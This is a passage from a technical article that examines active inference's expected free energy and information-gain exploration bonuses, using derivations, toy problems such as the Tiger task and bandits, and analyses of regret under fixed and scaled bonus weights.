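Subtracting the expected free energy G from the free energy of the future leaves E[ ln q(s | o) − ln q(s | π) ], the information gain. G is therefore the free energy of the future minus information gain, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that the epistemic term is part of G by construction.

They go further and argue that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. It can be written as

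FEF(π) = −E[ ln p̃(o | s) ] + information gain,

so an agent that minimises it seems to avoid learning. This needs a qualification, because −E[ ln p̃(o | s) ] is not the extrinsic term from the earlier split. If p̃(o, s) is the same product of p̃(o) and the posterior as before, this term contains an equal amount of information gain with the opposite sign. The two cancel and leave −E[ ln p̃(o) ]. Millidge and colleagues reach the same result in an appendix for the case of exact posteriors. Such an agent simply pursues its preferred observations, so extending free energy into the future gives it no reason to value information for its own sake.

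The free energy of the future is an upper bound on −E[ ln p̃(o) ], the expected surprise relative to the agent's preferences, so lowering it limits how high the expected surprise can be. If the agent's posteriors are accurate, expected free energy is a lower bound on the same quantity, so lowering it does not limit the expected surprise. Expected free energy can fall because the agent expects to learn more, even while its observations get no closer to its preferences.

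Earlier attempts to derive G from expected surprise run into a related problem. One of them averages over states and observations separately, as if they were unrelated. Turning the result into G requires assuming either that observations reveal nothing about states or that the agent's beliefs don't change when it observes, and in both cases there is no information to gain.

Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the *free energy of the expected future*:

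FEEF(π) = D(q(o, s | π) ‖ p̃(o, s)).

It measures how far the agent's predicted future is from the one it wants. It contains the same information term as G, and it reduces to F for an observation the agent has already made, so one objective can serve both perception and planning. With exact posteriors, it equals risk alone, which is G without the ambiguity term.

This example shows how the three quantities differ. Suppose an agent's preferred distribution is 80% soup and 20% bread. It can take soup, use a dispenser that randomly serves soup 80% of the time, or open a box, packed earlier, that has an 80% chance of containing soup. The agent has no further use for knowing what is in the box. The table gives each option's score in nats, assuming exact posteriors, and the agent picks the option with the lowest score.

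| Option | Free energy of the future | Expected free energy | Free energy of the expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take soup | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Use the dispenser | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Open the box | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that minimises the free energy of the future takes the soup. If it minimises expected free energy instead, it opens the box, giving up some of its preferred food to learn what somebody packed. If it minimises the free energy of the expected future, it is indifferent between the box and the dispenser, because its objective is for its observations to follow the 80/20 distribution, and random noise achieves this as well as information does. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge this attraction to unpredictable outcomes and describe it as a further exploratory term. If the agent's preferences were 99% to 1%, it would take the soup under all three objectives.

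The replacement therefore has a clearer starting point, but it requires accepting that an agent should try to match its preferred distribution. If that distribution gives soup 80% and bread 20%, the agent should aim to have bread a fifth of the time, which someone who prefers soup to bread does not usually want.

Millidge and colleagues don't argue against using expected free energy. They accept that exploration may lower reward at first and raise it later, and point out that researchers defend ordinary exploration bonuses in the same way. They also suspect that a full solution would have to model how time steps depend on each other and how the agent learns, as planning over belief states does.

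### Information as a processing cost

In Ortega and Braun's reading of information terms as processing costs, an agent has limited capacity to process information. It starts with a default probability p₀(a) for each action and can change it to p(a), but the change uses up some of this capacity. The agent therefore maximises

Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) D(p ‖ p₀),

where U(a) is the utility of the action and 1/β is the price of a nat of processing. The best choice is to make p(a) proportional to p₀(a) exp(β U(a)). An agent with cheap processing nearly always takes the best action, and one with expensive processing stays close to its defaults.

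Here the agent loses some reward for each nat of processing it uses. In the Tiger problem, suppose the agent must choose a door after one sound and by default opens either door with equal probability. Always opening the door on the quieter side takes 0.693 nats and raises the expected reward by 38.5. The agent should do this if it loses 10 units of reward per nat, or 6.9 in total, but should ignore the sound if it loses 100 units per nat, or 69 in total.

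The two readings are compatible, since information can be worth having and still hard to process. But whether a divergence in a model of an agent's choices is evidence of curiosity depends on its sign and on which two distributions it compares.

### Attempts to supply a justification

One reply to the criticism starts from the physics of systems that have settled into a steady state, in which the long-run frequency of each state no longer changes. Alessandro Barp, Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues developed such an argument for "precise" agents, which respond to their surroundings without adding randomness.

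An identity shows how such an argument can work. Let p(s, a) be the long-run frequency with which state s and course of action a occur together. Then, averaging over the states that go with a,

−ln p(a) = D(p(s | a) ‖ p(s)) − E[ ln p(a | s) ].

The left-hand side is small for actions the agent takes often. The divergence is a form of risk that treats the states the agent usually occupies as the states it prefers. If observations and actions correspond one to one in any given state, then p(a | s) equals p(o | s), and the last term measures ambiguity. The agent therefore most often takes the actions with the lowest combined risk and ambiguity.

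This describes how such an agent behaves, but it gives a designer little guidance. The "preferences" in it record where the agent tends to end up, whatever the cause. A designer who already has a reward function cannot conclude from the identity that the agent should also value information. Millidge and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier argument from steady states, which derives expected free energy from another quantity in physics, so one must then explain why an agent should minimise that quantity.

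Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, looked for a single definition from which all the usual versions of the formula follow. They consider four versions:

- information gain and extrinsic value;
- risk over observations plus ambiguity;
- risk over states plus ambiguity;
- an entropy term plus an energy term, which together favour reaching a wide range of preferred states.

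Champion and colleagues start from risk over observations plus ambiguity and show that it equals the version that names information gain as a separate goal. The two versions based on preferred states equal each other but are only an upper bound on the first two. Champion and colleagues know of no justification for starting from risk over observations plus ambiguity. From another starting point that does have a justification, they can derive only the two versions based on preferred states, not the one with information gain.

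The derivation of all four versions also requires an agent's preferred distribution of observations to be one that some mixture of preferred states would produce. Suppose there are two states and two observations, and each state produces its matching observation 60% of the time. An agent that wants to make one observation 80% of the time would need a preference of 2 for one state and −1 for the other, which are not valid probabilities. It can only want that observation between 40% and 60% of the time.

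The T-maze breaks this rule. An arm yields cheese at most 98% of the time, so within one arm the preferred distribution can favour cheese over no cheese by at most 49 to 1, but log-preferences of 6 and −6 favour it by about 163,000 to 1. Champion and colleagues trace such conflicts to notation, because many papers write p(o) both for the observations an agent wants and for the ones its model predicts.

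*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* takes another route. It keeps the ordinary variational free energy and adds three "epistemic priors" to the agent's model. One of them gives observations and states a weight proportional to

exp( D(q(θ | o, s) ‖ q(θ | s)) ).

Variational free energy includes the negative logarithm of every prior. For this prior, that term is a constant minus the information gained about the parameters. The other two priors supply the remaining parts of G in the same way. Minimising the free energy of the enlarged model therefore minimises the average G of the agent's plans plus a complexity term, which measures how far the planned future departs from what the agent's model predicts.

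The result is correct, but it restates the epistemic term instead of justifying it. The paper says that the priors are "not chosen to encode intuitive a priori preferences" and that their purpose is to make expected free energy appear. The same method would work for any bonus b, since a prior proportional to exp(b) adds −b to the free energy. Reversing the sign of the divergence would produce an agent that avoids information while still minimising variational free energy. The priors also, unusually, depend on the posterior, so the agent has to find beliefs that agree with priors calculated from those same beliefs.

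The method does have a practical benefit, because planning can use the same algorithms as perception. In the small T-maze, a full table of the agent's beliefs about the next four steps has 180,256 entries, and its size grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Splitting the table by time step makes the growth linear. The planner could therefore handle the key-and-door problem, which was too large for the existing active inference programs in the comparison.

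### When the term suppresses exploration

A designer who accepts expected free energy still has to compute it, and a poor approximation can reverse its effect. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) trained neural-network agents to move squares in an image to the bottom-left corner, and ellipses and hearts to the bottom-right.

The agents had one network that predicted the next state from the current state and action, and another that inferred the state from the next image. In the correct formula, the agent averages over states and observations together. Champion and colleagues followed a common simplification, in which the agent averages over the predicted states alone. The epistemic term then becomes D(prediction ‖ inference), which the agent minimises. The agent therefore does best when the image only confirms its prediction and it learns nothing.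 In the Tiger problem, the first listen would count as a loss of 0.34 nats instead of a gain of 0.27.

The agent with this term moved the shape down almost every time. It became good at predicting the effect of that one action and stayed uncertain about the others. Moving down also had an average reward of zero, because shapes ended up near the wrong corner as often as the right one. Repeating any other action would have led to a penalty for running out of time.

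Champion and colleagues tried five objectives with three ways of choosing actions. Only agents that maximised reward alone solved the task, and even they failed when they sampled actions with probabilities based on the estimated values. In another test, agents trained on reward for 200,000 steps before the epistemic term was added. Even at 1% of its full strength, the term sharply reduced their reward.

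The reversed sign may not fully explain the failures. One of the five objectives correctly rewarded a fall in entropy between prediction and inference, but the agent using it failed too, and in one set-up its training broke down numerically. Seeking information was also of little use in this task, since the image already showed the shape and its position.

Champion and colleagues found a related fault in problems small enough that every probability fits in a table. When they made observations less informative, the epistemic value fell, as it should. But it also fell when they kept the agent's prediction fixed and moved the prior used to compute the posterior away from it. An agent maximising this epistemic value would prefer observations that left its beliefs close to its prediction.

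In the Tiger problem, for example, suppose the agent predicts that the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, but calculates its posterior as if the left door had started at 90%. This mismatch lowers the average of ln p(s | o) − ln q(s | π) from 0.27 nats to −0.05, so the agent would count listening as slightly harmful.

Champion and colleagues (2024) calculate the beliefs before and after the observation from the same forecast, so the information gain can never be negative. Agents that use separate neural networks for prediction and inference don't have this guarantee, because the two networks can disagree.

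## How much reward a unit of information is worth

Expected free energy adds extrinsic and epistemic value with no explicit weight between them, because both are measured in nats. Rewards are not, so a designer who starts from rewards must first convert them into log-preferences. The preference precision ψ chosen for this conversion determines how much reward the agent will give up for a nat of information. The effect of ψ is easiest to see in an agent that knows the rules of its environment and is uncertain only about the hidden state.

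### Preference precision and the scale of rewards

With preferences proportional to exp(ψ × reward),

−G = ψ × expected reward + information gain + constant.

The constant is the same for all plans of equal length, and Wei assumes that it is zero. Dividing by ψ, which doesn't change which plan scores best, then gives

expected reward + (1/ψ) × information gain.

The weight on information is therefore 1/ψ, in units of reward per nat. A weight of 1 means the designer has set ψ to 1. Requiring the preferred probabilities to add up to 1 fixes the normalizing constant but not ψ.

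Rewards have no natural unit. An agent that maximises expected reward makes the same choices whether its designer counts in dollars or in cents. If the agent also adds information gain to its reward with a weight of 1, it will pay up to a dollar for a nat of information when the designer counts in dollars, but only up to a cent when the designer counts in cents.

Suppose a designer divides all the payoffs in the Tiger problem by 1,000, so that the safe door gives 0.01, the tiger's door −0.1 and listening −0.001. The best policy is still to open a door once one side leads by three reports. At that point, another listen would yield 0.0066 nats. With a weight of 1, this outweighs the penalty of 0.001, so the agent keeps listening. The table shows the results for a closed-loop planner with a weight of 1 and no limit on listening.

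| Payoffs divided by | Lead at which the agent opens a door | Average number of listens | Expected reward, in the original units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.2 | 5.16 |
| 100 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.19 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 7.1 | 2.84 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 10.0 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the penalties for listening use up everything the agent earns by opening doors.

A designer can avoid the arbitrary unit by starting from a preferred distribution instead of rewards. An agent whose preferred distribution is 80% soup and 20% bread values soup over bread by ln 4, or 1.39 nats. But the exchange rate now depends on the percentages. At 90% and 10%, the difference is 2.20 nats, and the agent would give up less soup for the same information. With ψ = 1, the original Tiger payoffs make the safe door about 6 × 10⁴⁷ times as probable as the tiger's door under the preferred distribution. Dividing the payoffs by 1,000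 reduces that factor to 1.12. Few designers would have a view on which factor is right. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) notes that researchers have largely overlooked how to specify the preference distribution.

*Active inference* (2019), a comparison with reinforcement learning, describes the theory as having no separate exploration parameter, but acknowledges that the precision of various priors "plays an analogous role". As ψ grows without bound, the weight on information falls to zero. Da Costa and colleagues show that, in fully observed problems, the agent in this limit maximises reward and uses the remaining term only to break ties, choosing the plan that leaves its future states most uncertain, which they describe as keeping options open.

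A standard active inference agent chooses each plan with a probability proportional to exp(−G), so a higher ψ also makes it choose the most rewarding plan more reliably. Some designers multiply G by a second precision to control the randomness of the choice separately. This scales both terms of G equally, so it doesn't change the exchange rate between them.

### Compensating for a planner that ignores future learning

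The right weight for information depends on how the agent plans. Suppose an open-loop planner in the Tiger problem considers only plans that end by opening a door. It replans after each sound, but each plan fixes in advance which door it will open. It therefore listens only if the information bonus exceeds the penalty of 1 for listening. The table compares it with a closed-loop planner that gives information the same weight.

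| Reward units per nat | Expected task reward, open-loop planner | Expected task reward, closed-loop planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −45 | 5.16 |
| 5 | −7.5 | 5.16 |
| 10 | 3.99 | 5.16 |
| 30 | 5.16 | 5.16 |
| 100 | 5.16 | 4.19 |
| 1,000 | 2.84 | 2.84 |

With a weight of 1 on information gain, the open-loop planner opens a door immediately. It behaves optimally with a weight between about 29 and 152. The closed-loop planner needs no information bonus, and a large one makes it listen too long.

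Wei proved a general result about this kind of compensation. He compared two open-loop planners with the Bayes-optimal policy in problems that continue indefinitely. One planner maximises expected reward, and the other also counts information with a weight of 1. For the first, the total discounted reward lost is at most

ε / (1 − γ) + (C + 1) γ Rmax I / (1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor, Rmax is the largest reward or penalty, and I is the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy. C limits how much more often a planner reaches any combination of belief and action than the optimal policy does. ε measures how much worse the optimal policy's actions look, on average, by the reward-only planner's own estimates. For the planner with the information term, the limit is lower by

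(C + 1) I / (1 − γ).

The improvement reduces the second term of the limit by a fraction of only (1 − γ)/(γ Rmax), which is about 1% if γ is 0.99 and the largest reward is 1, and about 0.01% with a penalty of 100, as in the Tiger problem. Both formulas are upper limits, and a smaller upper limit on one agent's loss doesn't prove that it loses less than the other.

One of the result's strong assumptions is that every action yields at least 2 nats of information. The proof replaces the √(2 × information gain) in Wei's earlier bound on the value of an observation with the information gain itself, which is valid only when the gain is at least 2 nats. The theorem does not cover the Tiger problem, because with two hidden states no observation can yield more than 0.693 nats. A gain of 2 nats requires at least eight states and eight possible observations. Even with 65,536 states, an agent can gain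 at most 11.1 nats in total if the state never changes, which is enough for five steps at 2 nats each. Wei calls the assumption conservative and notes that many problems are easier because their uncertainty disappears within a few steps.

He also assumes that the optimal policy's actions look no worse to the planner with the information term than to the one without it. His third assumption is that the reward gained by acting on a new observation is, on average, at least as large as the resulting fall in how much the agent still has to learn. The designer can meet this condition by multiplying all rewards by a large enough number, which increases the first quantity without changing the second. Without such a condition the bound would fail, because as rewards shrink towards zero, the bound for the planner with the information term eventually becomes negative, even though no agent can do better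 than the optimal one.

Sophisticated inference plans closed-loop, so it has no such loss for the information term to offset. Wei concludes that, depending on the environment, agents that use it may be distracted from their task unless reward outweighs information over the whole course of action.

### Rewards that depend on beliefs

An ordinary POMDP rewards an agent for being in a state or taking an action. In 2010, Araya-López and colleagues introduced the *ρ-POMDP*, in which the agent also receives a reward ρ(b) that depends on its belief state b. This suits tasks whose purpose is to find something out, such as surveying an area.

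Wei compares two choices of ρ, information gain and a reward for having low entropy after the next observation. The entropy reward is convex in the agent's beliefs, so it favours an agent that already knows a lot, whereas information gain favours one that knows little and is therefore more likely to distract an agent from its task.

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, prove that minimising expected free energy amounts to solving a ρ-POMDP with a particular reward for information. They start with problems like Tiger, where the agent makes as many observations as it likes and then commits to an answer. Their agent plans closed-loop, in the manner of sophisticated inference, with

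G(observe) = penalty − information gain + expected lowest G afterwards,

G(commit) = −expected reward.

Reversing every sign turns this into a Bellman equation in which the agent receives the information gain from each observation as an extra reward. The two agents therefore choose the same action in every belief state.

Cooper and Velasquez extend the result to problems where the agent also moves around, provided that neither moving nor observing changes the hidden part of the state. A medical scan meets this condition, but a biopsy that removes tissue does not.

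They conclude that the weight on information is "derived rather than tuned". Epistemic and extrinsic value both come from one formula and are measured in nats, so in their view the weight must be 1, and designers don't need to search for a new value for each task.

### Experiments with a weight of 1

Cooper and Velasquez compared three planners that look equally far ahead. One had no information bonus, one had a weight of 1, and one had a weight tuned for each problem. Besides Tiger, they used:

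- Diagnosis, where the agent identifies one of four conditions with two tests that are right 80% of the time;
- Bandit, where one of four arms pays 10 and the others pay 1, and the agent can inspect arms before pulling one;
- Tileworld, where the agent finds a target in a 6 × 6 grid using scans that each divide the grid in two;
- a two-state testbed, where a right answer gives 1, a wrong one −1 and an observation −0.1.

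In Diagnosis and Tileworld, a right answer gives 10, a wrong one −50 and each test or scan −1.

| Problem | Success and reward, no bonus | Success and reward, weight 1 | Success and reward, tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 99.5%, 5.15 | 99.5%, 5.23 | 99.4%, 5.19 (weight 20) |
| Diagnosis | 89.2%, −2.37 | 97.1%, −1.50 | 99.3%, −3.63 (weight 100) |
| Bandit | 69.6%, 5.65 | 87.3%, 6.27 | 99.8%, 3.78 (weight 100) |
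| Tileworld | 73.7%, −21.47 | 72.8%, −21.13 | 98.4%, −24.31 (weight 100) |
| Testbed | 90.5%, 0.49 | 97.1%, 0.39 | 99.9%, −0.40 (weight 50) |

A weight of 1 clearly helped in Diagnosis and Bandit, where the agent had to choose between several observations and looked only two or three steps ahead. It made no real difference in Tiger, and in the testbed it lowered the reward because the agent made more observations than it needed.

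The comparison with tuned weights has limited value because Cooper and Velasquez tuned them for success rate rather than reward. An agent tuned to be right as often as possible will lose reward by observing too much. Cooper and Velasquez tried weights from 0.01 to 200 and found that success was highest at 20 to 200. Reward was highest at 0.5 or 1, though weights from 0.5 to 2 gave almost the same reward.

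The version in which the agent moves around was tested on two larger problems. In RockSample, a standard benchmark, the agent crosses a grid, checks rocks from a distance and collects the good ones. In Structural Inspection, the agent tests components that may be faulty and receives a reward of −50 if it misses a fault.

| Problem | Reward, no bonus | Reward, weight 1 | Reward, weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
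| RockSample, 5 × 5 grid, 3 rocks | 14.00 | 15.67 | 15.67 |
| RockSample, 7 × 7 grid, 4 rocks | 14.39 | 15.47 | 13.47 |
| RockSample, 7 × 7 grid, 8 rocks | 11.75 | 19.57 | 20.82 |
| RockSample, 11 × 11 grid, 11 rocks | 13.64 | 13.64 | 13.66 |
| Inspection, 8 components | −17.85 | −20.60 | −22.82 |
| Inspection, 16 components | −46.09 | −45.71 | −43.51 |

No single weight on information gain is best in every case. With eight components to inspect, the planner without an information bonus clearly earned the most reward, although it diagnosed only 73% of components correctly, compared with 88% at a weight of 1. With sixteen components, a weight of 5 gave the highest accuracy and the highest average reward, though its lead in reward could be due to chance. In a navigation task where the agent learned about its goal just by moving, an agent that headed for the goal's most likely location beat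 the one with a weight of 1 on every grid size.

The benefit also disappeared when future rewards were heavily discounted. In Diagnosis, compared with planning without a bonus, a weight of 1 raised the success rate by 7.8 percentage points without discounting, by 7.0 points with a discount factor of 0.99, and by 1.0 point with 0.95, but lowered it by 1.6 points with 0.90. In Bandit, an advantage of 16.2 points without discounting became a disadvantage of 4.8 points with a factor of 0.90. Cooper and Velasquez explain that heavy discounting makes the agent disregard the later observations it would need for a confident answer. They found that the advantage needs a discount factor of at least 0.99 in problems with several kinds of observation. In Tiger, which has only one kind, discounting hardly changed the success rate.

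All these agents knew their environments' rules. When the Diagnosis agent instead overestimated the accuracy of its tests by five percentage points, it committed to a diagnosis too early, which lowered its success rate from 97.4% to 88.8%. Underestimating the accuracy by the same amount did no harm.

### Testing the claim that the weight is derived

The equivalence proof is correct, but it holds for any set of payoffs, so we can't use it to determine which scale is right. It applies to the Tiger problem both with its original payoffs and with those payoffs divided by 1,000, and in the second case the agent with a weight of 1 loses almost half of its achievable reward.

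Cooper and Velasquez put rewards directly into the formula instead of converting them to a preferred distribution, which they say avoids the hidden tuning in earlier work on active inference. But this amounts to setting ψ to 1, so whoever wrote down the payoffs also set the exchange rate between reward and information, probably without meaning to. Their agent always takes the action with the lowest G, which removes the precision parameter that controls randomness but doesn't affect ψ.

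Their remarks about units lead to the same conclusion. If both terms were logarithms of probabilities, switching from nats to bits would rescale both, and the weight would stay at 1. Because the rewards are ordinary numbers, the switch rescales only the information, so the weight has to change to compensate. Cooper and Velasquez accept this but give the new weight as 1/ln 2, or 1.44, which inverts the conversion. A nat is 1.44 bits, so a reward of 1 per nat is 0.69 per bit.

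They also offer a formula for when a weight of 1 should be close to optimal. It covers an agent that starts at even odds between two states and can observe once before answering. If the observation is right with probability p and has a penalty c, and right and wrong answers give R⁺ and R⁻, observing beats answering immediately when the weight exceeds

[ c − (p − ½)(R⁺ − R⁻) ] / information gain.

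In the Tiger problem, the formula gives (1 − 0.35 × 110) / 0.270, or about −139, but Cooper and Velasquez report −5.04. For the testbed, it gives about −3.1, but they report +0.60 and use this positive value to explain why the agent observed too much.

The corrected values don't change the conclusion that an agent with a weight of 1 will make the observation. A negative threshold means reward alone is reason enough to observe. But the formula gives only a minimum weight. A weight of a million also exceeds the threshold of −139, and would make an agent that can keep listening listen for far too long. Dividing all payoffs by 1,000 also divides the threshold by 1,000, so the threshold depends on the scale of the rewards.

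Cooper and Velasquez tested this more directly on 100 randomly generated two-state problems with different payoffs, accuracies and penalties for observing. They searched for the best weight in each problem and counted a weight of 1 as near-optimal if its reward was within 5% of the best reward or within 0.5 of it, whichever margin was larger.

| Planning horizon | Problems in which a weight of 1 was near-optimal |
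|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 32% |

They emphasise that the share rises with the horizon, but even at the longest horizon a different weight did noticeably better in about two thirds of the problems. The figures were almost the same (11%, 24% and 32%) when they restricted the test to problems where a wrong answer was at least ten times as bad as a right one was good, a restriction they expected to favour a weight of 1.

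One would expect the rise if the bonus compensates for short-sighted planning. A planner that looks one observation ahead misses most of the value of continuing to observe, so it often needs a large bonus. In the Tiger problem, for example, a bonus of 50 units per nat made such a planner optimal. A planner that looks further ahead needs the bonus less, and a small one does it little harm.

Their most striking result depends on the scale of the payoffs in the same way. On an 8 × 8 Tileworld, planning without a bonus succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 66.5% at a weight of 1. This can happen if the planner looks three scans ahead. The scans raise the expected reward of its answer by 2.90 but carry penalties of 3, so without a bonus it guesses immediately. They also yield 0.58 nats of information, which at a weight of 1 more than covers the shortfall of 0.10. If all payoffs were ten times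 as large, the shortfall would be almost 1, and the agent would guess immediately even at a weight of 1, although the problem would be the same.

A weight of 1 can still be a reasonable first guess for benchmarks like these, where an observation typically has a penalty of about 1 and a right answer gives about 10. On that scale, the bonus is too small to do much harm and sometimes corrects for a planner's short horizon. A designer with payoffs on another scale would have to convert them first, and choosing the conversion amounts to choosing the weight, which the derivation was supposed to make unnecessary.

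### Choosing a weight in practice

Other active inference researchers treat the weight as adjustable. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, call it a curiosity coefficient and give guidelines for tuning it. If the coefficient is too low, the agent settles on an action before resolving its uncertainty, and if it is too high, the agent loses reward by exploring unnecessarily. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) estimates the coefficient from the actions currently available. It raises the coefficient when those actions offer little information relative to the reward at stake, and lowers it as the agent learns.

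An agent that puts a fixed weight on information gain can lose reward indefinitely, even if it knows all the rules and rewards. Suppose one action always leads to the same state and gives a reward of 1. Another gives 0.5 and leads to one of two equally likely states, and the agent sees which one it has reached. This observation resolves 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the state, so at a weight of 1 the second action scores 1.193 and the agent always chooses it. It loses 0.5 on each trial and learns nothing that could help it later. A weight below 0.72 would prevent the mistake here, but any fixed positive weight will cause it if the two rewards are close enough. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that the state-information term can make total loss grow in proportion to the number of trials, even for an agent that knows the rules and rewards from the start.

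## What information bonuses cost over many trials

An agent that learns the rules of its environment while acting may give up on its best action after a few unlucky results and never discover the mistake. Rewarding parameter information gain encourages the agent to try actions it knows little about, but may not prevent this. The information gain shrinks faster than the errors it is meant to guard against, so an agent that gives it a fixed weight can still settle on the wrong action permanently.

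### Regret

Regret is the reward an agent loses, summed over time, compared with always taking the best action. If μ* is the average reward of the best action and μ(aₜ) is that of the action the agent takes on trial t, then

regret after T trials = Σ [μ* − μ(aₜ)].

An agent that never settles on the best action keeps losing reward at a steady rate, so it has *linear* regret, which grows in proportion to the number of trials, T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per trial shrinks towards zero. For example, if regret is 10√T, the average loss per trial is 1 after 100 trials and 0.01 after a million.

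*Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) averages regret over the environments the agent considers possible, weighted by its prior. The Bayes-optimal policy for T trials minimises this average. Other researchers want a guarantee for each environment, which is stricter because an agent with low average regret can still do badly in an environment that its prior makes unlikely.

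### Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 1, and arm B's rewards average 1.05 with a standard deviation of 1. The agent knows A's reward but starts with no idea of B's average. After n pulls of B, the agent's estimate of that average is typically wrong by about 1/√n.

If the first ten pulls are unlucky by that amount, the agent estimates B's average at 0.73. An agent that always chose the higher estimate would switch to A. The agent learns nothing about B by pulling A, so it would never switch back and would lose 0.05 on every later trial.

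An *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithm avoids this by choosing the action with the highest plausible average reward. One version scores B by

estimated average + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of trials so far. After ten pulls of each arm, B's bonus is 0.77 and its score is 1.51, so the agent pulls B again. If the agent leaves B alone for a while, ln t keeps rising, and so does B's bonus, until the agent gives B another try.

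The agent loses some reward to this caution when B is the worse arm. If B's average reward were only 0.95, the agent would pull it about 800 ln t times. The agent would lose about 460 units of reward over the first 100,000 trials, but only about 92 over the next 900,000.

*Thompson sampling* explores at random instead. The agent draws a value for each arm from its posterior and pulls the arm with the highest draw, so it takes each action with the probability that the action is best. After the unlucky start, the agent gives B a 20% chance of having a mean reward above 1, so it pulls B about one time in five, and those pulls correct its estimate.

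### Why information gain fades too fast

Now suppose the agent instead receives a bonus for parameter information gain. If payouts are normally distributed, the next pull of B provides ½ ln(1 + 1/n) nats of information about B's average. This is close to 1/(2n), while the typical error is 1/√n.

| Pulls of B so far | Typical error in B's estimated average | Information gain from the next pull (nats) | Reward per nat needed to cover the error |
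|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.0477 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.0050 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.0005 | 63 |

Between 10 and 1,000 pulls, the error falls by a factor of 10 and the information gain by a factor of about 95. A weight that is right after 10 pulls is therefore far too small after 1,000.

With a weight of 1, the agent scores B at 0.78 after the unlucky start and abandons it. Milder bad luck can have the same effect, since B's score has at least a 38% chance of falling below 1 at some point over ten pulls. Unlike the UCB bonus, the information gain from an arm does not rise while the agent leaves it alone, so the agent does not return to B.

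Kandemir and Çelikok prove that the mismatch also holds for agents learning which states their actions lead to. If an action has m possible next states and the agent has tried it n times, the information gain from trying it again is at most about m/n. But if those states differ enough in value, after any fixed number n of trials there is at least a 1 in 64 chance that the agent underestimates the action's value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The information gain scales like a variance and the underestimate like a standard deviation, so no constant factor can make them match.

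The mismatch depends on the environment staying the same. If B's average drifted by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 between trials, the agent could never learn it exactly. The typical error would level off at about 0.32 and the information gain at about 0.05 nats, so a fixed weight of about 6.5 would keep the bonus as large as the typical error indefinitely. If the agent stopped pulling B, its uncertainty about B and the bonus for pulling it would grow until the agent tried B again.

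This may explain a result in Marković and colleagues' 2021 paper, *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits*, which compared an active inference agent with versions of UCB and Thompson sampling. The active inference agent was inefficient in the long run when payout rates stayed fixed, but did substantially better than the other two when the best arm changed from time to time.

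### Linear regret with a fixed weight

A larger weight on information delays the problem without removing it. With a weight of w, the bonus for B stays larger than a typical error for about w²/4 pulls. By then the error has shrunk to about 2/w, so the agent can still abandon B if B's advantage is smaller than that. With a weight of 40, the agent is fairly unlikely to abandon B if its advantage is 0.05, but may well do so if its advantage is only 0.01.

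Kandemir and Çelikok prove that, for any fixed weight on the information bonus, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action can have regret that grows linearly with the number of episodes. For each weight, they construct a four-state environment in which the agent makes one choice that matters per episode. A risky action leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, and a safe action leads to a state worth slightly less than one half. The risky action is better on average, but with probability at least 1 in 24, early bad luck makes the agent abandon it permanently.

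With a weight of 1 and a weak prior, the unlucky agent takes the risky action at most 1,152 times, however many episodes follow, and then loses about 0.003 per episode. With a weight of 10, the limit rises to 56,448 and the loss falls to about 0.0004 per episode. The environment is therefore tailored to the weight. A designer who knew that no two actions differed by less than some amount could choose a weight large enough to avoid serious harm.

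A designer without that knowledge must raise the weight with the planned number of trials, K. In the two-armed example, if one arm is worse by g, an agent with weight w pulls it about w/(2g) times and loses about w/2 in total. If the agent wrongly abandons an arm that is better by up to 2/w, it can lose up to 2K/w. Both losses grow only as √K if the weight is proportional to √K. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that a weight on raw information gain must grow at least this fast to keep regret in proportion to √K, unless the prior is extremely optimistic.

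Active inference agents that choose at random also keep pulling the worse arm after they have learned both averages exactly. If such an agent picks each arm with a probability proportional to exp(ψ × average reward), and its preference precision ψ is 20, it pulls the worse arm 27% of the time. To reduce this to 1%, the designer must raise ψ to about 92, which cuts the value of a nat to about 0.01 units of reward. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that regret is linear for every fixed precision, because the agent never stops taking inferior actions.

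### A precursor from 2009

Kolter and Ng found much of this in 2009. They proposed an exploration bonus that shrinks as 1/n, and *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports two theorems about it. With this bonus, an agent nearly matches the Bayes-optimal policy on all but a limited number of steps. But with any bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n, in some environments the agent falls short of the best policy for that environment on an unlimited number of steps.

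The theorems are compatible because they use different standards. Even the Bayes-optimal policy can give up on the best action, as an agent following the Gittins index sometimes does. A bonus that shrinks as 1/n suits a designer who trusts the prior and cares about a limited future. In one standard test problem, Kolter and Ng's agent found the best policy with fewer samples than an agent built for the stricter guarantee. The 1/n bonus is too small for a designer who wants low regret in every environment.

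### The square-root correction

Kandemir and Çelikok repair the bonus by taking the square root of the information gain. Their argument starts from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far an average can move when beliefs change. If a quantity varies over a range R, its averages under two distributions p and q differ by at most

R √(D(p ‖ q) / 2).

Information gain is the average of such divergences, so the standard deviation of the agent's belief about an action's value is at most R √(information gain / 2). For a slot machine with five wins and five losses, the information gain is 0.040 nats, which gives an upper bound of 0.141. The actual standard deviation is 0.139.

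Their corrected agent, *calibrated active inference*, therefore uses a bonus of

2R √(ℓ × information gain),

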